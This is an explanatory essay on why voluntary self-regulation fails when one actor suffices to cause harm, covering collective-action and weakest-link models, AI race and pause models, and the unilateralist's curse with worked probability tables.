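# Why voluntary restraint can fail when one actor is enough to cause harm

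## What voluntary self-regulation is, and why the number of actors matters

Voluntary self-regulation is when individuals, firms, professions or states limit their own conduct without a law or treaty compelling them to. It is usually quicker to set up and easier to adjust than legislation, which makes it attractive for technologies that change fast, but it binds only those who agree to it. For many kinds of harm this is tolerable, because partial participation still helps. A river gets cleaner if nine of the ten factories polluting it stop. The limitation is more serious for single-actor harm, meaning harm to many that one person, group, firm or state can cause without help from the others. One laboratory that fails to secure a dangerous virus can start an epidemic, even if the nine others that hold it keep it locked away.

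### The forms it takes

The smallest form of self-regulation is one person refusing to take part. In September 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, a company that develops AI models, quit and called for a pause in the technology's development, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Scientists have sometimes sought a moratorium, a temporary and usually voluntary halt to an activity. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a scientist in this position will persuade few people if he keeps his reasons to himself, but explaining them spreads the dangerous idea.

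Companies can act together through an industry code, such as Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, traces the code to the reputation that chemical firms share. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, the shares of other chemical firms fell too. Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, finds that such codes appear in industries that the public and government already distrust. A single company can also set a policy for itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a company giving up revenue by refusing to build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties. States can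 also restrain themselves, as when President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, more than two years before the treaty banning their possession opened for signature.

The line between voluntary and compulsory regulation is blurred. A reference entry at FindLaw ranks self-regulatory rules by legal force, from formally binding rules, through norms that members enforce by ostracism, to standards that anyone may ignore. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) even includes schemes that firms must join by law. A voluntary promise can also become enforceable after it is made. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that in September 2026 executives of six technology companies signed a pledge at the White House, not backed by any law, to put internal controls and outside audits on their most advanced AI models.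 Yet because the pledge is public, the US Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks it, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. In an industry such as aviation, by contrast, Boeing cannot certify its own planes as ready to fly, as Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*.

Most of the technologies at issue are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Official definitions vary. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) compares the European Commission's definition, which covers goods with both civil and military uses, with a 2004 National Academy of Sciences definition, which covers legitimate biology that someone could misuse for terrorism, and a still wider one that includes accidents. Under any of these definitions, a blanket ban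 would sacrifice the benefits. Outsiders also cannot tell a laboratory's purpose from its equipment, which makes verification (checking from outside whether a party keeps its promise) difficult. Robert Rosner, in his preface to the volume, adds that it is also hard to find out who broke the rules. Investigators can sometimes trace radioactive material to its origin, but tracing is much harder in biology and may be practically impossible in information technology.

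### Competition, misjudgement and malice

Restraint can fail for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

With competition, an actor wants to hold back but fears losing out to those who do not. This is a collective-action problem: all would gain if all held back or contributed, but each has reason not to. Askell and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies. Testing a system thoroughly takes time and money, and a company that does it may lose the advantage of being first to market. They list five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

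- the developers trust one another;
- all gain a lot if all cooperate;
- a company that cooperates alone does not lose much;
- a company that cheats does not gain much;
- everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates.

The argument holds only if moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and latecomers often do better. Where it applies, the remedies work by changing incentives and providing assurance. Verification helps because a company has less to fear when it can see its rivals holding back. The obstacles include the free rider, who benefits from others' restraint without showing any, and the free driver, who can impose an outcome on everyone because acting alone is cheap.

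A well-meaning actor can cause harm without any rivalry, by wrongly judging that an act is good. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and in which the government has banned nuclear physics to keep the method secret. Someone then publishes it because he sincerely believes the benefits outweigh the risks. When any one of several such people can act on his own judgement, risky acts happen too often, a tendency called the "unilateralist's curse". An entire group can also be wrong together. Before the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom distinguishes such cases from competition by asking whether the actors would still have gone ahead if they had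 been able to coordinate properly. If so, a pact among them would not have helped, and they needed better information or a reviewer with the authority to stop them.

A malicious actor wants to cause harm. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that people vary so much that someone will be willing to do almost anything, however self-defeating. Reassurance about rivals would not stop such a person, and neither would a second opinion on the risks. The remaining options are policing, defences against the attack, and keeping the means out of reach.

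Real episodes can combine these. Bostrom imagines that the builders of the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to know for sure. They would presumably have wanted to wait, but fear of a German bomb might have pushed them to go ahead. The remedies can also conflict. Open discussion of a danger is a good way to correct an honest mistake, but it can also give instructions to someone malicious.

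### The chance that at least one acts

Suppose that each of N actors has the same chance p of committing the harmful act in a given year, and that they decide independently. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts is whatever is left over:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this reasoning to estimate how long a society survives once many people can end it. With p at 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are these:

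| Number of actors (N) | Chance that at least one acts in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 9.5% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Every actor in the table has the same 99.99% chance of getting through the year without doing the harm, and only the number of actors changes. With roughly 6,900 actors, the chance that at least one does the harm reaches 50%. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors, because Sotos multiplies the number of actors by the number of years in the exponent. For example, 1,000 actors over ten years carry the same risk as 10,000 actors over one year.

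When the total yearly risk is small, it is close to N times p, where N is the number of capable actors and p is the chance that each one acts in a given year. Cutting the number of actors tenfold therefore reduces the risk about as much as making each actor ten times less likely to act. Sotos calculates that a society has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if N times p stays below about 7 in 10,000. For nuclear weapons he counts only two actors, the leaders of the United States and Russia, so each can carry a yearly risk of up to 0.035%. With a million actors, each would have to stay below 7 in ten billion, which Sotos suspects human nature may not allow.

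The formula rests on three assumptions, and each can fail.

The actors may not be independent. They live through the same wars and economic slumps, and if a common cause prompts many of them at once, the harmful acts cluster in the same years. For the same average p, more years then pass without a harmful act, so the formula overstates the risk. Imitation can make the formula understate the risk, because a widely publicized failed attempt may raise p for the other actors.

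The value of p will also differ between actors. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) corrects for this in its appendix by counting an actor who is twice as dangerous as the baseline as two actors, so three people at six times the baseline add fifteen to N. This is accurate only while p is small. For a given average p, differences between actors increase the risk. Ten thousand actors who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance produce a 63% risk, but if 9,999 of them are harmless and one is certain to act, the average is the same and the risk is 100%. Sotos concludes from this that any spread in p shortens survival, which goes too far, because uncertainty about a p that all the actors share has the opposite effect. If there are even odds that p is zero for everyone or 2 in 10,000 for everyone, 100,000 actors produce a risk of about 50%, whereas a known p of 1 in 10,000, the same average,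 would make harm nearly certain.

The last assumption, that one act suffices, may matter most in practice. An actor who tries may fail, so p has to mean the chance that an actor both tries and succeeds. Sotos therefore counts only those who could both make a weapon and deliver it. Some catastrophes also take many acts. If the harm needed ten separate successes in one year, 100,000 actors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding that year, would have a roughly 54% chance of causing it, while 1,000 actors would have almost none. Bostrom similarly distinguishes a bomb that destroys one city, many of which would be needed to ruin a civilisation, from a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. The case for worrying about large numbers of actors is much stronger for the pathogen.

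### Who signs, and what they control

Advocates of a voluntary scheme often point to how many have joined it. The OECD treats coverage as a condition of success and says it matters more as the possible harm grows. That is sensible, but the number of members can be badly misleading.

Suppose 1,000 actors have an average yearly chance of causing harm of 1 in 10,000, and 900 of them sign a pledge and keep it perfectly. If all 1,000 were equally risky, only 100 risky actors remain, and the yearly chance that at least one causes harm drops from 9.5% to about 1%. But if the 900 signers would never have caused harm anyway, the other 100 carried all the risk, at 1 in 1,000 each, and the chance stays at 9.5%.

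A pledge lowers the risk only as far as it changes what somebody would otherwise have done. It may change a good deal when competition tempts the signatories to do what they have pledged not to do, but it probably changes very little when people want the harm, since they either stay away or sign and lie. A pledge can also attract the worse performers. Lenox reports that dirtier chemical firms tended to join Responsible Care, apparently for the cover that membership gave them. The programme let firms monitor themselves and had no record of expelling anyone. Membership was therefore poor evidence of restraint, though the firms with most to improve had at least joined.

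A pledge by suppliers, unlike a pledge by users, can deny access to people who have pledged nothing. This works where access can be controlled at a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or supplier that every would-be user must go through. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Those companies could then refuse malicious customers. By the table's figures, if suppliers' refusals cut the number of people able to do the harm from 100,000 to 1,000, the yearly risk falls from near-certainty to 9.5%, even if no one becomes less willing to do it. A developer who keeps a powerful program on his own servers and decides who may use it is also a supplier in this sense.

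One supplier that sells to everybody can undo the caution of the rest. This makes suppliers' joint protection a weakest-link good, a shared good whose level depends on whoever contributes least. But a dozen companies are easier to watch, persuade or pay than 100,000 customers. The more serious worry is that chokepoints weaken over time. Nuclear weapons have a good chokepoint, since a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and both are very hard to make. But Rosner notes in Harris's volume that high-precision machine tools, once rare, are now within the budget of a well-funded terrorist group.

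### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on voluntary restraint is indirect because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would compare societies that rely on it against a catastrophic technology with societies that do not. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, and the figures above show how much the results can depend on those assumptions. Laboratory games put real people in the position of the one member who can spoil the result, with small sums of money at stake. Records of past attacks and accidents, together with forecasts, give some idea of N and p, though mostly for older and weaker means of causing harm. Statistical studies of industry programmes can compare members with non-members, but they deal with common harms such as pollution, where partial success is still useful.

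The most directly relevant evidence comes from case histories in weapons, biology, DNA orders, software and AI. There are few of them, and a decade without incident may be due more to technical difficulty or luck than to voluntary commitments. The choice of cases can also bias the result. For example, the OECD drew on 23 case studies, most of which had not been independently evaluated, and left out areas where self-regulation had not worked.

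## Models of competition and free riding

### Why large groups fall short

*Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* (Taylor, 1987) defines public goods as goods that any member of the public may benefit from, whether or not he contributes. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups supply too little of them, even when every member wants them, because each member pays the full cost of his own contribution but gets only a share of the benefit. Suppose a contribution costs $10 and produces $100 of benefit, spread evenly over the group. In a group of five, the contributor gets back $20 and so gains $10. In a group of 100, he gets back only $1, so he would rather let others pay, although his contribution would leave the group $90 better off.

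The working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) credits Thomas Schelling with the point that each actor's restraint achieves less as the number of actors grows, while the temptation to abandon it stays the same. This argument needs some modification when one actor is enough to cause harm.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Olson's argument is easiest to see when contributions add up. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that they may combine in other ways, and illustrated this with an imaginary island called Anarchia. As Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) retell it in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Anarchia has no government, and each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along his own coast. The island is flat, so if the sea comes over one dike, it floods everybody.

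Suppose three citizens put in 1, 3 and 5 units of effort. What they get depends on the kind of good:

- If they are paying into a common fund, the contributions add up to 9.
- If they are building dikes, the lowest one counts, and the island has 1 unit of protection.
- If they are each looking for a cure that all can use, only the best result counts, and they have 5.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) argue in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that free riding should be least when the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, and greatest when the largest contribution does. A citizen who neglects his dike gets flooded himself, but one who stops looking for a cure can still use a cure that somebody else finds.

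When one actor is enough to cause harm, restraint works like the dikes, as in the earlier case of ten laboratories holding a dangerous virus. This is mildly encouraging, because a laboratory that dislikes epidemics gains nothing by being the careless one, except that it saves the cost of the precautions.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original paper, describes two neighbours who each match the other's contribution up to a personal limit. Beyond that limit, more protection isn't worth what they would have to contribute, however much the other contributes. Without an agreement, the best they can do is therefore to both contribute up to the less willing neighbour's limit.

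If two neighbours both have low dikes, neither gains by raising only his own, so the dikes may stay low even if both would prefer them higher. This is a problem of assurance, because each would do his part if he were sure of the other, and doubt alone can stop them both. People who play such games for money often end up at the low level, at least in large groups. Uncertainty about costs makes the problem worse. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when people know only their own costs, several outcomes are still possible and even the best of them is inefficient.

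### "Someone will do it anyway"

If one citizen of Anarchia will never build a dike, his neighbours' dikes are useless and they may as well stop building. People argue in the same way that there is no point in holding back from a dangerous technology, because someone else will go ahead.

The argument that restraint is pointless because an outsider will cause the harm anyway works if the outsider is certain to act, if he would act just as soon without anyone's help, and if further acts would do no further damage. These are strong assumptions, and restraint can still be worthwhile if any of them is false.

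Restraint may gain time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries developing AI, with one six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The figures are illustrative, and a delay is useful only if somebody uses it, for example to do safety research or build defences.

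The same model illustrates how restraint can deny others access. If the leader holds back, a follower who depends on the leader's discoveries would act later, or perhaps not at all if the missing step were hard enough, so he would not really "do it anyway". Restraint can also limit the scale of harm, because a second company selling a dangerous product may reach customers the first did not, and a second release of a virus may start an outbreak in a country that had kept the first one out.

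### An example with n firms

Often "someone will do it" really means that someone might. A simple example shows how much that matters.

Suppose n firms could each release a dangerous product. A firm that releases gains g. If anyone releases, every firm loses h, however many releases there are. Each firm thinks that every rival will release with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all n − 1 rivals hold back is then (1 − q)^(n − 1). Only in that case does the firm's own restraint prevent the harm and save it h. Otherwise the harm happens regardless, and the firm has given up g for nothing. Holding back therefore pays only if:

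h(1 − q)^(n − 1) > g

With g = 1, h = 5 and q = 5%, the results are these:

| Number of firms (n) | Chance that all rivals hold back | Expected loss that a firm avoids by holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 4.75 |
| 10 | 63% | 3.15 |
| 20 | 38% | 1.89 |
| 32 | 20.4% | 1.02 |
| 33 | 19.4% | 0.97 |

With up to 32 firms, each does better by holding back. With 33, the expected saving from restraint falls below the gain of 1, so each does better by releasing, even though the firms are no greedier and trust each rival as much as before. Every firm can make this calculation, so the 5% estimate of the chance that any given rival will release no longer holds. They all release, and each ends up with 1 − 5 = −4, whereas each would have ended up with zero if all had held back.

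Increasing the size of the harm helps surprisingly little. Raising h from 5 to 50 raises the limit only from 32 firms to 77, while halving q to 2.5% with h still at 5 raises it to 64. Making each rival somewhat more predictable thus does nearly as much for restraint as making the harm ten times worse, which counts in favour of verification and against relying on warnings alone.

The example also shows when the argument that "someone will do it anyway" fails. Suppose a firm loses a further 0.5 by releasing, even after another firm has released. The limit then rises from 32 firms to 43. If the further loss is more than 1, a firm does better by holding back however many rivals it has, even if all of them are certain to release.

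### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues make a similar comparison for two AI companies. They use four payoffs: a if both cooperate, b for a company that cooperates alone, c for one that cheats a cooperating rival, and d if neither cooperates. If a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when:

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Their five conditions for cooperation come from this inequality. Trust raises p, and each of the other four makes holding back more attractive by changing one payoff. In the example above with only two firms, a is 0, b is −5, and c and d are both −4. A firm should then hold back if it is more than 20% sure that its rival will too, which is a modest level of trust.

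If each company gains more by cheating than by cooperating, whatever its rival does, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither has a reason to hold back, even if it fully trusts the other. They will hold back only if something changes the payoffs. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also benefit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

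Companies could also make winning less valuable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely. Sharing would lower c in the inequality, provided that a company that cheated and won still shared its profits.

Askell and colleagues think their model probably makes cooperation look too hard because it treats the choice as one-off, while real companies meet repeatedly and can build trust early and retaliate later. But the model also assumes that each company understands what the other has done. Real safety promises are often vague enough for two companies to disagree about whether either has broken them.

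### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful n teams choose to be when they race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

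A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability matters more than cutting corners.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

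Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

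More teams usually mean more danger. A team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by being careless, because its carelessness does damage only if it wins. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners in that situation and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

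Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Merging also helps by reducing the number of teams.

Less intuitively, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When they know everyone's capability, the leader chooses how safe to be based on its lead over the runner-up, and takes large risks if that lead is small. When each team knows only its own capability, the race can be safer or less safe than when they know everyone's, depending on μ and e.

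Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model. Extra teams make the winner less careful but, unlike extra actors in the n-firm example, they don't add possible sources of harm. If the losers could later build dangerous systems too, the number of teams would matter more than the table shows. The model also assumes that the race ends. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a developer with a comfortable lead has less reason to sacrifice safety.

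### Models from 2025 and 2026

Several newer models let competitors respond to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace that neither firm controls. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The harm therefore depends on the capabilities of the more advanced firm.

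If the risk is low, permanent joint restraint is not stable, because either firm gains by racing. If the risk is high, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist. Both firms would then do better if both showed restraint, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately, so racing is the better reply by a small margin.

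Faster safety research and patience make restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide a new model before deploying it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At some intermediate levels of risk, restraint is sustainable only if firms can't hide new models for long.

This differs from the result of Armstrong and colleagues, for whom more information was dangerous, because the two models concern different uses of information. Teams in the older model learn how close the race is and choose their level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival has abandoned restraint and can still react. Ideally, an agreement would reveal whether companies comply without revealing how close they are to one another. This will be difficult for AI, since inspectors cannot check a limit on capability without learning something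 about capability.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a similar choice faced by two states. Each can pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they fear it less than they fear losing. In an intermediate case, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level.

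The preprint's fourth case, "Subversion", is the most troubling for voluntary restraint. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Assuring the laggard that the leader has stopped would not help, since the laggard would race anyway. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the model does not make a pause look easy.

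Even a pause that both sides want may not last. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing while the two countries hold back, so a country that secretly restarts needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. The follower would need 12 months at the beginning of the pause and 5.74 months after two years. Deterring a secret restart therefore requires more and more monitoring, and in Gan's main example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

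Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that states find it hardest to cooperate on a technology when it is new, because its effects are uncertain and only a few states possess it. Cooperation gets easier later, but by then industries and early rules have become entrenched. When one actor is enough to cause harm, waiting carries a further risk, because as the technology spreads and agreement becomes easier, more states also become able to cause the harm.

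In evolutionary models, actors don't need to calculate far ahead. They tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others, and the modeller works out which strategies spread. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied pledges this way in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development*. Developers could choose whether to promise to act safely, and either their peers or an institution punished those who broke the promise. This led to good outcomes across the races they modelled. The result supports pledges backed by penalties, which most voluntary pledges lack.

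Later work adds more participants. Users in *Trust or Check?* (2026) choose among five strategies that differ in when they adopt an AI system and how often they check its output. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes regulators who either trust developers or demand verification, and commentators who decide whether to spend resources investigating developers' claims. These additions are realistic, since a developer's reputation depends on somebody checking, but they also give the modeller more payoffs to choose.

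### What the models take for granted

None of these models can establish how large the risks are. Gan's main example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. Fudenberg and Koh leave the level of risk open but assume that firms know it and agree on it. In reality, much of the dispute between developers who want to slow down and those who don't is about how large the risk is.

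The three models from 2026 also have only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by citing the concentration of computing power and talent, which is reasonable for the most advanced systems. But a two-player model leaves out the case where both leaders stop and a third party, or a hundredth, can eventually do what they stopped doing. The n-firm example suggests that including this case could change the answer completely.

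Everyone in these models would prefer that the disaster not happen, even if they are greedy, frightened or distrustful. In 2015 the economist Martin Weitzman described a different problem, the free driver. His example was solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to leave it to others, but spreading particles is so cheap that a single country could do it for the whole world.

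Suppose that four countries would like 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If cooling costs almost nothing and no country can undo another's, the world gets 1.5 degrees, because the country that wants the most decides for everyone. As with the search for a cure, the largest effort determines the outcome, but here it may leave the other countries worse off. Promises of restraint from the first three countries would change nothing, because the fourth is not competing with them and does not regard the result as harmful. Weitzman proposed that countries decide together how much cooling to allow, by supermajority vote.

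In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, acted alone in releasing balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking official approval. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. The Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, but the company continued its launches in the United States and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know what the company was releasing and where.

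## Models of honest error and of malice

### The unilateralist's curse

In the cooling example, the country that wanted the most cooling decided for everyone. When people want the same thing but judge the facts differently, the most optimistic of them can decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Austin thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting, so in 1859 he imported a dozen or two from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

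In the model, each of N actors can carry out some act alone. Nobody knows the act's true value to the common good. Each actor estimates it with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. No actor is selfish, and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

Suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead wrongly if his error is above +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The at-least-one formula then gives the chance that somebody acts:

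| Number of actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Bostrom and colleagues round the figure for four actors up a little and describe it as passing 50%.

The curse is weaker for acts that are clearly very harmful. If the true value is −2, it takes 31 actors for the chance that at least one goes ahead to pass 50%, and if it is −3, it takes more than 500. Small groups are therefore most at risk from acts that are harmful but debatable.

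Five actors who can each act alone rarely miss a good opportunity. If the true value of an act is +1, nobody takes it only if all five are too pessimistic, which happens about once in 10,000 times. If each of them could instead veto the act, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto resolutions, they would block it 57.8% of the time. Giving everyone a veto over risky projects would therefore lead to too little action instead of too much.

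### The winner's curse and how cautious to be

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose an item is worth $100 and five bidders estimate its value with errors that have a standard deviation of $10. The highest of the five estimates averages about $112, so if everyone bids their own estimate, the winner usually overpays. With more bidders, the average estimate tends to be closer to the true value, but the highest estimate tends to be further above it.

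A sensible bidder therefore offers less than his estimate, since winning would be a sign that he had overestimated. Similarly, an actor considering acting alone should ask what the act is probably worth given that nobody else wants to do it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate should be before he acts. They assume that true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that harmful acts are as common as beneficial ones. A lone actor should go ahead whenever his estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. If four actors follow this rule, the chance that at least one of them carries out an act worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. They also miss an act worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens if each acts on any estimate above zero.

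An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) contains a simpler version. Each actor sees a green light or a red one, and the light is right 75% of the time. Suppose good and bad acts are equally common and equally large. Ten actors who always act on green will carry out 94% of the bad acts. They do best if each randomly acts on green only about 22% of the time. The group then carries out 43% of the bad acts but still 83% of the good ones, and the net benefit is about seven times as large.

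These rules work without communication, which is useful when actors don't know who the others are. But each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally cautious. Bostrom and colleagues admit that real people can rarely do such calculations.

### The principle of conformity

Under their general remedy, the principle of conformity, anyone who acts for the common good and could carry out or block something alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways of doing this.

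One option is deliberation, where the actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This works best when possible, but the actors may not know of one another, and people often still disagree after a full discussion. Discussing whether to publish something dangerous can itself cause the harm, as Szilard found.

Another is what they call meta-rationality, in which an actor adjusts his belief because others disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and know one another's conclusions, cannot disagree. Real people start from different assumptions, so the theorem is of limited help. The caution thresholds are also a form of meta-rationality.

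With moral deference, an actor keeps his opinion but lets the group decide what happens. The group might follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote. An actor who cannot reach the others can imagine how such a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias towards action, though it does not protect against that person's poor judgement.

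For five actors and the same errors as before, the methods compare as follows:

| Who decides | Chance of carrying out an act worth −1 | Chance of missing an act worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor alone | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One chosen actor | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The average of all estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Voting does nearly as well as pooling everything the actors know, and is much easier to arrange. It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to act have a vote, the result may lean towards action, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Millions of others who might bear the consequences would also have no vote. If one of five countries intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four have good reason to exclude it from the vote.

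### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues found it embarrassing that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

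Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right and forget the others. Humanity may also have been lucky, since its many bets on science were so closely related that they amounted to something like one large bet. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. They acknowledge in the draft that if people are still too deferential, removing the curse would make things worse. They suspect that science now rewards originality enough that the old deference has faded, but they don't measure this.

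*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It argues that groups still punish dissenters, people still go along with a majority that is plainly wrong, and better ways of doing things are hard to find, and that a general rule of conformity would add to these problems. Its examples of beneficial lone actors include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983.

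The examples are weaker than they look. Schindler and Tubman defied people whose aims they rejected, while the model is about people who share an aim. A commenter on the essay makes the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Petrov departed from procedure by showing restraint. The essay accepts that weapons technology needs more care, but holds that its dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals matter little there. This argument is more convincing for bombs than for new biology. Gene drives, for example, make nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene. They might stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria or might damage ecosystems, and scientists disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

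Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already deal with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite hints of side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Entrepreneurs should often try ideas that most people think are worthless, because failures do little harm to others. He also thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start a major geoengineering project against the world's wishes.

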